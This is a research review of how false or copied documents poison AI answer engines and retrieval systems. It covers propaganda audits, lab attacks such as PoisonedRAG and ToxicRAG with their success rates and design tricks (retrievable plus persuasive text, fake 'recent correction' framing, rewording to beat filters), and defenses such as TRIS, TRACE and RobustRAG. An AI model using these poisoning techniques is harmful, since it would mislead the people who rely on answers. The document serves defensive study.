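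Some of that improvement would have happened anyway. Chatbot answers vary, and Full Fact was looking at questions that a model had just answered wrongly. A model that gets a question wrong half the time at random will appear to correct half of its errors when asked again. Other outlets may also have published corrections in the meantime. Asking each question several times before publication and holding back some of the fact checks for comparison would separate these effects, but the delay would leave some false claims uncorrected for longer.

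Some models cited the articles, which is the best evidence that the articles helped. Grok and one Gemini model correctly identified a picture of burning ambulances as AI-generated after retrieving Full Fact's article. But two other Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth as real after the correction appeared. A published correction helps only if the engine retrieves it and the model applies it to the question.

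OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had tested models through developer channels rather than the products most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images, so a model that couldn't open a post may have been guessing. Google said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google tested the website after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the result can't show how the website would have answered before they appeared.

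### When many copies work

Publishing many copies of a claim works best when nobody else has covered the subject. Greene and Shapiro found less propaganda in answers to general questions about Ukraine than in answers about particular Kremlin narratives, which fits the results of the 13-question audit. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, described by NPR, also found that AI tools were less accurate when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

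In such a void, repetition may add little. One page was enough to spread Germain's invented hot-dog championship, and in the Fudan experiment extra copies seemed mostly to add links to answers that already cited the invention. The Pravda network's millions of articles probably help it more by covering many claims than by repeating each one. Its operators don't need to predict which obscure claim somebody will ask about, because the network has already copied a story on it, often in several languages.

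When a subject is well covered, a model can retrieve news reports and fact checks alongside the copied propaganda, and its answer then usually casts doubt on the propaganda. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda did not use it to support a false claim. But about a third of those 30 presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a copied falsehood more credit than it deserves.

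Reliable coverage in one language does not necessarily protect people who ask questions in another. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that AI assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers about the Latvian election, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Some of these answers may have rejected the claims in the sources they cited. The rates did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. An assistant that also searched in Latvian before answering a question in Russian would have had better sources to choose from.

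## Laboratory tests of how few false documents change an answer

To find out how many false documents it takes to change an answer, researchers can build their own retrieval system, add a chosen number of false documents and compare its answers before and after. Audits of live chatbots can't show this number, because the auditor rarely knows what else the engine retrieved.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this kind in *PoisonedRAG*. Their attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few documents to the system's database but can't read the rest of it or use the language model that writes the answers. All the results below come from the stricter version of the test, in which the attacker also has no access to the retriever, the software that selects passages.

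A false document changes an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model adopts its answer. Zou and colleagues tested the two conditions separately. Text written only to be retrieved filled all the available places in the search results but changed 3% of answers. Text written only to mislead the model filled about half of the places and changed 69%. Documents that did both changed 97%.

In mathematical terms, the attacker chooses a set of false documents, Γ, to maximize

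(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, Eₖ(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Aᵢ ]

This expression is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. M is the number of targeted questions, Qᵢ is one of them, and Aᵢ is the false answer the attacker wants for it. D is the original database, Γ is the set of false documents added to it, and D ∪ Γ is the two combined. Eₖ is the k passages the retriever selects for the question, and LLM(…) is the answer the model writes from the question and those passages. The bracket equals 1 if that answer matches Aᵢ and 0 otherwise.

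The team used three public sets of questions, each with its own database. For each of 100 questions per set, they added five false documents and let the system retrieve five passages. These are the results for Google's PaLM 2:

| Question set | Passages in the database | Correct before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
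| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

A large database offered little protection. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions even when the database held 21 million passages from Wikipedia, because a false document competes only with the few passages that closely match the same question.

The scoring slightly overstated success because it counted any answer that contained the false name. GPT-4 once wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber in ours, which counted as a success. When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers to the Natural Questions set by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

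The language models tested in PoisonedRAG are now several generations old, and many other attacks have followed. Xu and colleagues found 64 papers published by April 2026 that mainly present attacks on retrieval systems, 42 of which describe planting false material before retrieval. Some attacks target images, programming documentation or the stored memories of AI agents. Others try to influence the answers to whatever users later ask about a topic, rather than to a fixed list of questions.

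### One document per question

Planting five documents for every question takes a lot of work and makes discovery more likely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that PoisonedRAG works only when its documents outnumber the passages that support the correct answer. They examined 50 questions in an unpoisoned system and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer.

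Their claim is too strong, because a single false passage among five changed about half of the answers in PoisonedRAG's own tests. But their count helps explain that result. Usually only one or two of the other passages contradict a lone false one, and the rest are just on a related subject.

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack, CorruptRAG, that needs only one document per question. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, introduced another, AuthChain. *ToxicRAG*, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), introduced the most recent attack, which uses documents that present the false answer as a recent correction to something people used to accept. Lu and colleagues compared all of these attacks on four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families, using one document per question for each attack. The ranges below cover the four models.

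| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG (stronger version) | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

A false document's content mattered more than its rank. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG placed a false document first in the results for 90% of questions and ToxicRAG did so for only 47%, yet ToxicRAG succeeded about twice as often or more.

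However, ToxicRAG's databases were very small. Lu and colleagues kept only the passages that the question sets link to the 100 test questions. For Natural Questions, this left 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 false documents, so almost half of the database was false. On average, more than two of the five retrieved passages were false, although some of them were written for other questions.

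The MS-MARCO test was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages in a database that was about 1% false. At least one false document reached the top five results for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. If every success depended on a retrieved false document, the models gave the false answer in more than nine out of ten cases where they received one, and most failures occurred because no false document reached the top five.

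Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each test once, that different attacks may have been tested on different questions, and that the attacker knows the question in advance. Results also seem to vary widely between runs. The paper's separate comparison of retrievers appears to repeat the main setup for one model, Llama 3 8B, but ToxicRAG scored 71%, 70% and 56% there, compared with 88%, 80% and 62% in the main results. These differences are mostly larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the next-best attack. The results are therefore good evidence that one document is often enough, but weak evidence about which attack is best.

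### How many of the retrieved passages are false

Zou and colleagues also fixed the number of false passages among the five that the model received, which removes retrieval from the test.

| False passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

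The first false passage had by far the largest effect, and two were enough to change at least about two-thirds of the answers. The model evidently did not take a majority vote among the five passages. The majority calculation in the first section of this report is therefore too optimistic for systems like this one, because it assumed that a single false source would be outvoted.

Evidence is mixed on how well retrieving more passages dilutes the false ones. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages instead of five, with five of them false, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack with the same numbers of passages, and it succeeded 87% of the time. They used GPT-3.5 instead of PaLM 2, and their much smaller database probably had too few relevant passages to fill the other 45 places. If so, extra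 passages help only when they contradict the false answer.

### What the model already knows

A model may know from its training that a retrieved claim is wrong. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested how much this knowledge helps by showing models short news reports and asking whether the claim in them was true. Some of the false claims contradicted well-known facts, while others were about invented people, so no model could have known anything about them. Each claim appeared in three identical reports from different invented outlets.

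| Model | Accepted lies about invented people | Accepted lies about known facts | Accepted true updates to known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 90% | 24% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 31% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 16% | 11% |

Knowledge from training protected the models well against false documents, but it also led them to reject most true updates. An answer engine that behaved this way would reject a true report that a company had changed its chief executive almost as often as a false one.

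These results seem hard to reconcile with PoisonedRAG, which changed more than 90% of answers even though many of its questions were about well-known facts. Different instructions may explain the gap. Zou and colleagues told the model to answer from the supplied passages, so their high success rate may partly reflect the model following that instruction. Metales and colleagues asked the model to judge whether a claim was true. The instructions given to commercial answer engines are mostly unpublished, so it is unclear which experiment these engines resemble more.

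Zou and colleagues report a case in which GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, the acetate ion, despite five false passages meant to make it answer "sulfate ion". But the example passage they print says the ion is typically called acetate, so the model could have taken the answer from the attacker's text.

### Three copies of one report

Metales and colleagues mainly asked whether models treat reprints as independent confirmation. They used 80 lies about invented people and varied the number and wording of the reports. For the last column, they added a note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story.

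| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, were much more likely to accept a false claim after three copies of a report than after one. Gemini Flash accepted almost any single report, so repetition could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

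Gemini Pro was more sensitive to wording. It accepted every lie when it appeared in three different wordings, but 76% when the three copies were identical. Someone trying to mislead Gemini Pro would apparently do better to reword a story than to copy it. Different wording is poor evidence that sources are independent, since any newspaper or language model can rewrite a press release.

A model should treat three labeled reprints like one report, but none of the four did so consistently. Llama and phi4 ignored the note, while Gemini Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim, including the true ones. When the researchers also allowed "Unsure" as an answer, Gemini Pro chose it for every claim with the note, which is reasonable when it had no other information about the person.

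Llama and phi4 accepted fewer lies after ten copies than after three, and the researchers cannot fully explain why. Some of phi4's replies ran past the length limit before it reached a verdict, but its acceptance rate was still only 61% when those replies were excluded. Gemini's rate did not drop, so sending more copies would not reliably reduce an attacker's success.

Other researchers have found a similar weakness when sources disagree. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment called GroupQA, in which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh documents that offered distinct support.

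### Reputation against repetition

A good reputation could in principle make up for a lack of copies. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts about a fictional person, building or company and asked which value was right. They first left out the sources and then attributed each table to one. The effect of the sources is the change in the probability that the model assigns to an answer:

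source preference = P(answer, sources named) − P(answer, no sources named)

The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media in three ways:

| Evidence for the social media answer | Average shift from the original preference | Which side the models preferred |
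|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two users | 34 points | Social media |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6 points | Government |

Showing the table twice had almost as much effect as adding a second source. But when a single table was attributed to two users, the models kept to the government's answer. They were responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people supporting it. Telling the models that repetition alone should not influence their choice reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

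The two studies got different results for repetition from a single source, even though both tested Llama 3.2 3B. In Metales and colleagues' test, the model accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet, but in Schuster and colleagues' test, one user's repeated table swayed it. This is probably because the tasks differed. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two conflicting answers, while Metales and colleagues let it reject a claim that nothing contradicted. An answer engine faces the first task when its sources conflict and something closer to the second in a data void.

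In Metales and colleagues' test, models accepted three differently worded reports at almost the same rate whether they were attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News or to invented outlets. When the three reports were identical, phi4 and Gemini Pro accepted fewer of them under the well-known names, perhaps because rival newsrooms would not normally publish the same text.

Both studies used invented facts and short, forced answers, with little or no room for reasoning. Neither tested the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled copies better than the smaller models, so the newest models may do better still. But it favored reworded reports, which suggests that the problem could persist in a less obvious form.

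### From a fixed database to the open web

PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG skip the hardest part of a web attack by putting false documents straight into the database. Someone attacking ChatGPT or Google first has to get a page crawled, indexed and ranked, and Guerra and colleagues found that pages on a new website may never get that far.

Ranking is also simpler in the laboratory, where the retriever sorts passages by how closely they match the question. An attacker who knows the question can therefore write a document to match it. In Chen and Koudas's data from ChatGPT, by contrast, similarity of meaning explained little of the ranking. The laboratory tests also had no spam filter to block the false documents and no moderator to delete them.

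Live engines also rewrite the question. Zou and colleagues tested a similar change by paraphrasing their questions, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. The rate fell to 72% when they attacked an AI agent that wrote its own searches. On HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, the agent gave the false answer 58% and 52% of the time. An agent differs from the basic system in other ways too, so rewriting may not account for the whole drop.

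The number of competing pages matters as well. In Chen and Koudas's study, ChatGPT retrieved 26 pages per question. A single false page would be only 4% of those, and it would take five to make up 19%, about the same proportion as one passage in five.

These obstacles could greatly reduce the number of people a false page misleads. On Natural Questions, a single false passage changed 48% of answers when the system retrieved it. If a page were equally effective but an engine retrieved it for only a hypothetical 2% of relevant questions, it would mislead about 1% of the people who ask. Nobody seems to have measured the real retrieval rate for well-covered subjects.

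In some respects, though, the laboratory attacker has a harder task than a real one. PoisonedRAG's attacker can't try out the system, while anybody can ask ChatGPT a question, read the answer and revise a planted page. The laboratory questions also have known answers supported by genuine passages. A real attacker can choose a subject that no genuine passages cover, as the Fudan team did with its invented fuel-tank protocol.

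So an attack that succeeds 90% of the time in the laboratory may succeed less often on the web, or possibly more often. The results that carry over best concern what happens after retrieval. One false passage can be enough to change an answer, and models are poor at recognizing copies.

### Company document stores

Many organizations run chatbots that answer questions from internal manuals, policies and support pages, much like the systems tested in the laboratory. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAGSentinel* that an attacker needs only write access to the database. Hundreds of employees in a company may have that access, and some systems also index text from outsiders, such as customers' support requests. Zou and colleagues name a company insider as one possible attacker.

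Such a database may hold only a few thousand documents, with one or two on any given question, and may have no reputation ranking or spam filter. The questions are also predictable, since employees regularly ask about expenses, leave and passwords. The small size of ToxicRAG's databases is a serious weakness for predicting attacks on the web, but it is about right for a small company's help pages. However, no company would expect half of those pages to be false.

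A company has defenses that the open web lacks. It can usually see who added a document, and an employee who plants a false one risks being fired. It can also restrict who may edit its most important documents.

AI agents with long-term memory are another close match. They save notes from earlier tasks and retrieve them later, and Xu and colleagues list three attacks that plant false records in that memory. A chatbot that uses only Wikipedia is a partial match, because anyone can edit most articles but volunteers remove many false edits. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

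Honest mistakes can mislead a chatbot in the same way. Suppose a company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 but leaves the old policy in a shared folder. The old document matches a customer's question as well as the new one does and is worded just as confidently. It would probably change the answer less often than the laboratory documents did, because nobody wrote it to deceive a model. But if three departments have saved copies, the experiments on repetition suggest that the chatbot may well answer with the old policy.

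## Detecting planted pages and copied claims

The operator of an answer engine needs to detect both copied claims and planted pages. Detecting copies lets the operator count ten reprints of a wire story as one report. A planted page is a false page that somebody publishes to change the engine's answers. Most copied pages are honest reprints, and a planted page need not resemble any other, so a tool that finds copies can miss planted pages completely.

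### Comparing the wording of two pages

Search engines have long removed duplicate pages to save storage. Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling*, part of an online textbook, cites estimates that as many as 40% of web pages duplicate others. The standard method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of a few words, then divides the number of sequences in both texts by the number in at least one to get the Jaccard overlap.

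Take a one-sentence version of AP's false missile report, a light edit of it and a full rewrite:

- Original: Russian missiles crossed into Poland on Tuesday killing two people
- Edit: Russian missiles flew into Poland on Tuesday killing two people
- Rewrite: Two people died on Tuesday when missiles from Russia hit Poland

The original has eight three-word sequences. Changing "crossed" to "flew" changes three of them, so the original and the edit share five of the 11 distinct sequences between them, an overlap of 0.45. The rewrite makes the same claim but shares no sequence with the original, so its overlap is zero.

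Changing one word lowers the overlap less in a whole page than in a shorter text. A 500-word article has 498 three-word sequences, so a copy with one changed word still has an overlap of 0.99 with the original, well above the textbook's example threshold of 0.9. But nine scattered one-word changes are enough to bring the overlap below 0.9.

Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long, so the software stores a short sketch of each page. It puts all possible sequences in a random order, records which of the page's own sequences comes first, and repeats this with 200 different orders. The chance that two pages have the same first sequence equals their Jaccard overlap, so the share of matches among the 200 is a good estimate of that overlap.

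Even ordinary editing makes copies harder to detect with this method. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, collected 27,210 articles from old American newspapers and had people group those from the same original story. Two reprints of a story had an average overlap of only 0.30, because local editors had shortened the text and scanning had introduced errors. Overlap should be higher between web pages, which have no scanning errors, but editors still shorten wire stories.

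Two studies disagree on whether comparing embeddings, which represent meaning rather than wording, detects copied text better than comparing word sequences. Silcock and colleagues trained a model to give reprints similar embeddings. Its groupings scored 91.5 for agreement with human groupings, where 100 is perfect, while counting word sequences scored 75.0. Metales and colleagues found that word sequences worked better on more recent news. They compared 63 pairs of articles that shared a source with 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event. When one pair of each kind was compared, overlap of five-word sequences gave the same-source pair the higher score 90% of the time, while embeddings and similar models did so 61% to 76% of the time.

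The two results are compatible. Silcock and colleagues trained their model on reprints, and most of the other articles in their test were about something else. Metales and colleagues used general-purpose embeddings on the harder problem of distinguishing a copy from an independent report of the same event, which naturally has much the same meaning. *Rewrite the News* (2026), a study of reuse among news agencies, had a similar problem. Its similarity score averaged above 0.7 for both paraphrased and non-paraphrased text.

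Metales and colleagues also tried treating an article as a copy if it added few names or figures. This test identified only 11 of the 63 same-source pairs, because journalists who rewrite a press release usually add some. Ten rewordings of one false story by a language model will probably get past a word-overlap test, and an embedding test loose enough to catch them would also flag independent reporting as copied.

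### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, compared the facts that sources state and ignored the wording. They assumed that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful, independent sources will often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare the search for shared mistakes to a teacher looking for identical wrong answers in a multiple-choice quiz. The false story of a United Airlines bankruptcy was one of their reasons for studying the problem.

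Suppose that each source is wrong 20% of the time, that there are 100 equally likely wrong answers to each question, and that a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other source. Dong and colleagues used these values for a test on online bookstores. The probabilities for a single fact are:

| What the two sources say | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
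| Same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Same false answer | 0.04% | 16.0% | 400 |
| Different answers | 36.0% | 7.2% | 0.2 |

Two independent sources give the same false answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 100, or 0.04%. If one source copies from the other, they give the same false answer when the original is wrong (20%) and the copier takes that entry (80%), which has a probability of 16%.

Each shared answer multiplies the odds of copying by its ratio. If the chance of copying starts at 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. One shared false answer raises them to 100 to 1, a probability of 99%, while ten shared true answers raise them only to about 1.5 to 1, or 61%.

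The ratio of 400 depends on there being 100 equally likely mistakes. If so many people believe the same wrong answer that two mistaken sources agree half the time, the ratio drops to about 8. A common misconception is therefore much weaker evidence of copying than an odd name or an invented percentage.

The method depends on knowing which answers are false, which is what the operator is trying to find out. The software therefore starts with a guess and repeats the calculation. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with ten sources that list US state capitals. Three sources named Albany as the capital of New York and three named New York City. In the first round, the software calculated an 84% chance that New York City was right and a 7% chance for Albany. But the three sources that named New York City also shared other mistakes, so the software gave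 their answers less weight. Albany's probability rose to 77% in the second round and 94% by the fifth.

The bookstore test used 24,364 listings from 877 sellers, many of whom had apparently copied author lists from one another. Dong and colleagues checked the author lists for 100 books against the covers. The most common list was right for 71 books, and allowing for copying raised this to 83. The full method, which also allowed for each store's accuracy and for similar spellings, got 89 right. A vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right for 58, so those stores were not especially reliable.

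The researchers also simulated deliberate falsification against 25 ordinary sources, five of them independent. A group of 1,000 falsifiers that copied one another completely could not change any facts. Six could change one fact if each filled in half of its other entries at random, which made them look independent. Four could do so if their leader was right about everything else and the others copied most of its entries, though this last kind of group needed more than 700 members to change five facts. A planted article that puts one lie among accurate statements resembles the group of four, so this method would probably give little protection against it.

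*A Survey on Truth Discovery (2015)* points out that the method also fails when sources copy from a good source. Hundreds of newspapers that reprint accurate AP stories share almost no mistakes, so they look independent. When AP does make an error, they all repeat it, and the software accepts it as true unless another source contradicts it. The same happens in a data void, where every available page may contain the made-up claim.

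The method also needs facts in a form that software can compare, such as a table of books and authors. To use it on news articles, an engine would first have to extract the claims, and extraction mistakes could look like disagreements between sources.

### TRIS and the attacker who rewords the question

Tests for planted documents can look for signs of an attack even if only one such document exists. TRIS, by Bin Munir and colleagues, checks passages after the search step and before the language model writes its answer. It has three filters:

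- The clustering filter sorts the passages into groups by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
- The wording filter rejects a passage whose opening words closely repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's documents do.
- The consistency filter has a language model answer the question from memory. It then rejects passages that strongly contradict this answer without evidence of a genuine update.

The team tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three public question sets, planting five documents per question and retrieving 50 passages. Together, the clustering and wording filters cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, the wording filter alone cut the rate to 4%, so nearly all the protection depended on a quirk of one attack.

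An attacker who knows about that filter can simply reword the question at the top of each document. The researchers tested this, along with an attack that uses access to the retriever to optimize the text:

| Attack on Natural Questions | No defense | Clustering and wording filters | All three filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 67% | 3% | 9% |
| Rewords the question | 45% | 32% | 15% |
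| Optimizes text for the retriever | about 74% | 53% | 28% |

Rewording the planted documents barely affected the search step, where an average of 4.97 of the five still reached the top 50. The consistency filter recovered much of the lost protection but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The filter also relies on information from the model's training. On ten questions about later events, it made no judgment and let every passage through. It would presumably do the same for an invented disease or fuel-tank protocol.

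Bin Munir and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for individual passages, but it can be estimated from their averages. In the test with reworded questions, the clustering and wording filters removed on average about 17 of the 50 passages, including about 2.5 planted ones. That is roughly half of the planted passages and about a third of the honest ones. Removing 17 passages at random would have caught about a third of the planted ones, so the filters did only somewhat better than chance.

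The team describes attackers who know more than this one did, such as which embedding model does the clustering or where the thresholds lie, but did not test TRIS against them. Even so, TRIS received a tougher test than most defenses, because Xu and colleagues found that researchers rarely test a defense against attackers who know how it works.

### Tracing the words that influence a model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look at how the retrieved text affects the model. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token, a word or part of a word, influences the chance that the model will produce the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". In mathematical terms, the influence of token i is

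‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

Here x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the tokens, y is the phrase, and ∇ₓᵢ is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in xᵢ would change the log probability. Punctuation, common words and words from the question don't count.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each retrieved document and looks for words or phrases that recur across several documents. It then repeats the measurement with each recurring phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:". If influential words still recur across the documents, it raises an alarm. In a PoisonedRAG attack, the recurring words usually include the false answer, so an investigator can also use them to learn what the attacker wanted the model to write.

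The researchers tested PoisonedRAG on six small open models, with five documents planted and five retrieved per question. A sensitive detection setting caught more than 90% of attacks on nearly all the models, and a strict one kept false alarms below 10% overall, but no single setting did both. A balanced setting caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions, on average across three of the models.

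False alarms were much more common when honest documents agreed. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 sets of genuine passages in which at least three supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised an alarm in 39% of tests on them. They acknowledge that TRACE detects recurring influence but can't tell whether the agreement is honest. An answer engine that acted on every alarm would discard some of its best-supported answers.

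The paper does not test an attacker who knows about TRACE, but it says the method cannot reliably detect a single planted document and may not reliably detect reworded answers. Chen and colleagues argue that planting fewer documents weakens an attack. That is true of PoisonedRAG, but newer attacks with one document per question still changed most answers in the laboratory. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an outside auditor couldn't run it on ChatGPT, though OpenAI could.

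### Dates, accounts and timing

Fluent planted text that fits its surroundings is hard to recognize from the text alone. Xu and colleagues recommend relying more on provenance, the record of where a document came from. But only four of the 56 papers on defenses in their survey focus mainly on protecting or tracing the stored documents.

Liu and colleagues, the Fudan University team, suggest several signals that don't depend on the text. They did not test any of them as a detector, and they state that the detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. Each signal also has an innocent explanation:

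| Signal | Why it is suspicious | Honest activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Recent first publication | All pages on a supposedly established subject are new | Breaking news, a real product launch |
| Account history | An account suddenly changes subject | A freelancer or agency with varied clients |
| Synchronized posting | Similar posts appear on several sites within minutes | A wire story or press release |
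| Very fast citation | An engine cites a page before anyone has had time to check it | News, or an engine with a fast crawler |

The team's $14 purchase of posts about an invented imaging method would have triggered all four signals. But the team derived some of these signals from that purchase, so it can't also be used to test them.

A page can display any date, so publication dates are useful only if the engine also records when it first fetched the page. Google's crawler had fetched the old United Airlines story days before Google News indexed it as new, so checking that record could have stopped the error. The record is less help against an attacker who publishes a page and waits a few months before promoting it.

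Account history may be the most promising signal. Tang and colleagues uncovered a promotional network starting from two accounts, which suggests that links between accounts can expose a large operation. However, the publishing platform holds most of this information, and the answer engine usually has access only to the finished page. Vendors can also buy or build up older accounts.

Synchronized posting is good evidence that posts share an origin, but it can't show whether that origin is a planted campaign or a press release. An engine could count such posts as one source without deciding whether anyone had done anything wrong. Fast citation is the least useful signal for prevention, because it appears only after the engine has shown the page to someone.

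Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody should label an individual page as paid promotion without outside evidence. They propose using the signals to decide which pages to review first.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if planted pages are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 page in 1,000 is planted, and that a detector catches 95% of planted pages and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Among 100,000 pages:

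| | Planted | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged pages (4.5%) are planted. For half of the flagged pages to be planted, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

These error rates are much lower than TRACE's. If attackers had targeted 1 question in 1,000, about 1 in 150 alarms from TRACE's balanced setting would be correct. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about rare attacks and recommend TRACE only as a first screening step.

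Removing flagged pages automatically would be a mistake. In the illustration, it would delete 21 honest pages for every planted one. Some of those honest pages would belong to small publishers who write about subjects nobody else covers, and removing them could create the data voids that attackers look for.

Leaving a flagged passage out of a single answer does less harm, and the results for TRIS give a rough measure of that harm. On Natural Questions, the system with TRIS answered 74% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 76% with no attack and no filter. On HotpotQA, where an answer often requires facts from several pages, accuracy was 58%, compared with 74%. Other pages can usually replace one that the filter wrongly removes, unless the answer depends on that page.

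A weak detector is more useful when people review the pages it flags. Reviewers in the illustration would check 2,093 pages instead of 100,000 and still see 95 of the 100 planted ones. At ten minutes a page, that is about 350 hours of work, which a large company could do for 100,000 pages but not for the whole web.

A larger share of flagged pages will be planted if an operator runs the detector where planted pages are common. In the shopping test by Tang and colleagues, for example, the promotional network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the team could retrieve. At that rate, 69% of the pages flagged by the same detector would be planted.

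Requiring a second detector with the same error rates to agree would also raise the figure from 4.5% to 69%, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. A product launch can produce new pages, synchronized posts and fast citations at once, so three alarms about it may provide little more evidence than one.

Reviewers are also slower than an engine that cites new posts within the hour, so they mostly reduce how long a falsehood circulates after it has reached users. While a flagged page awaits review, an operator can limit its influence on answers without knowing whether it is false.

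## Limiting how much one source can change an answer

Any filter will miss some false pages, so several research groups have tried to build systems that still answer correctly when one gets through. An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into the model's context together, so a single false passage can affect the whole answer. The defenses below limit how much any one passage, website or origin can contribute.

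### Answering from one passage at a time

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and software then combines the answers. A false passage can affect only the answer based on it, and the other answers may outvote that one.

Combining the answers takes some care, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. The simpler of RobustRAG's two methods uses keywords:

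1. The model answers the question once for each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts a keyword once per answer, however often it appears there.
3. The software discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any of the passages.

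In the tests with short answers, a keyword survived if the number of answers containing it was at least

min(0.2n, 3)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. Suppose that seven passages give Everest as the highest mountain, a planted one gives Fuji, and two don't help. Then n is 8 and the threshold is 1.6, so Everest survives with seven votes and Fuji drops out with one.

If five or fewer passages produce an answer, the threshold is 1 or less, so a keyword from a single planted page can pass. With these settings, RobustRAG gives little protection in a data void.

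The second method combines the passages as the model writes. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage, and software adds up each token's probabilities. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no passage can add more than 1 to a token's total, however persuasive its text. When the totals of the two leading tokens are too close, the system can use the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

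### What RobustRAG guarantees

RobustRAG offers certified robustness, a mathematical proof that, for a particular question, no text in a given number of false passages could make the answer wrong. The proof is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where the system takes a majority vote among the passages. For the guarantee to hold, the right answer's lead among the genuine passages has to be larger than the number of false passages. Suppose an attacker controls one passage out of ten. If five of the nine genuine passages support the right answer and three support another, the right answer leads by two and still wins when the attacker's vote goes to the other answer. If the split is four to three, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee.

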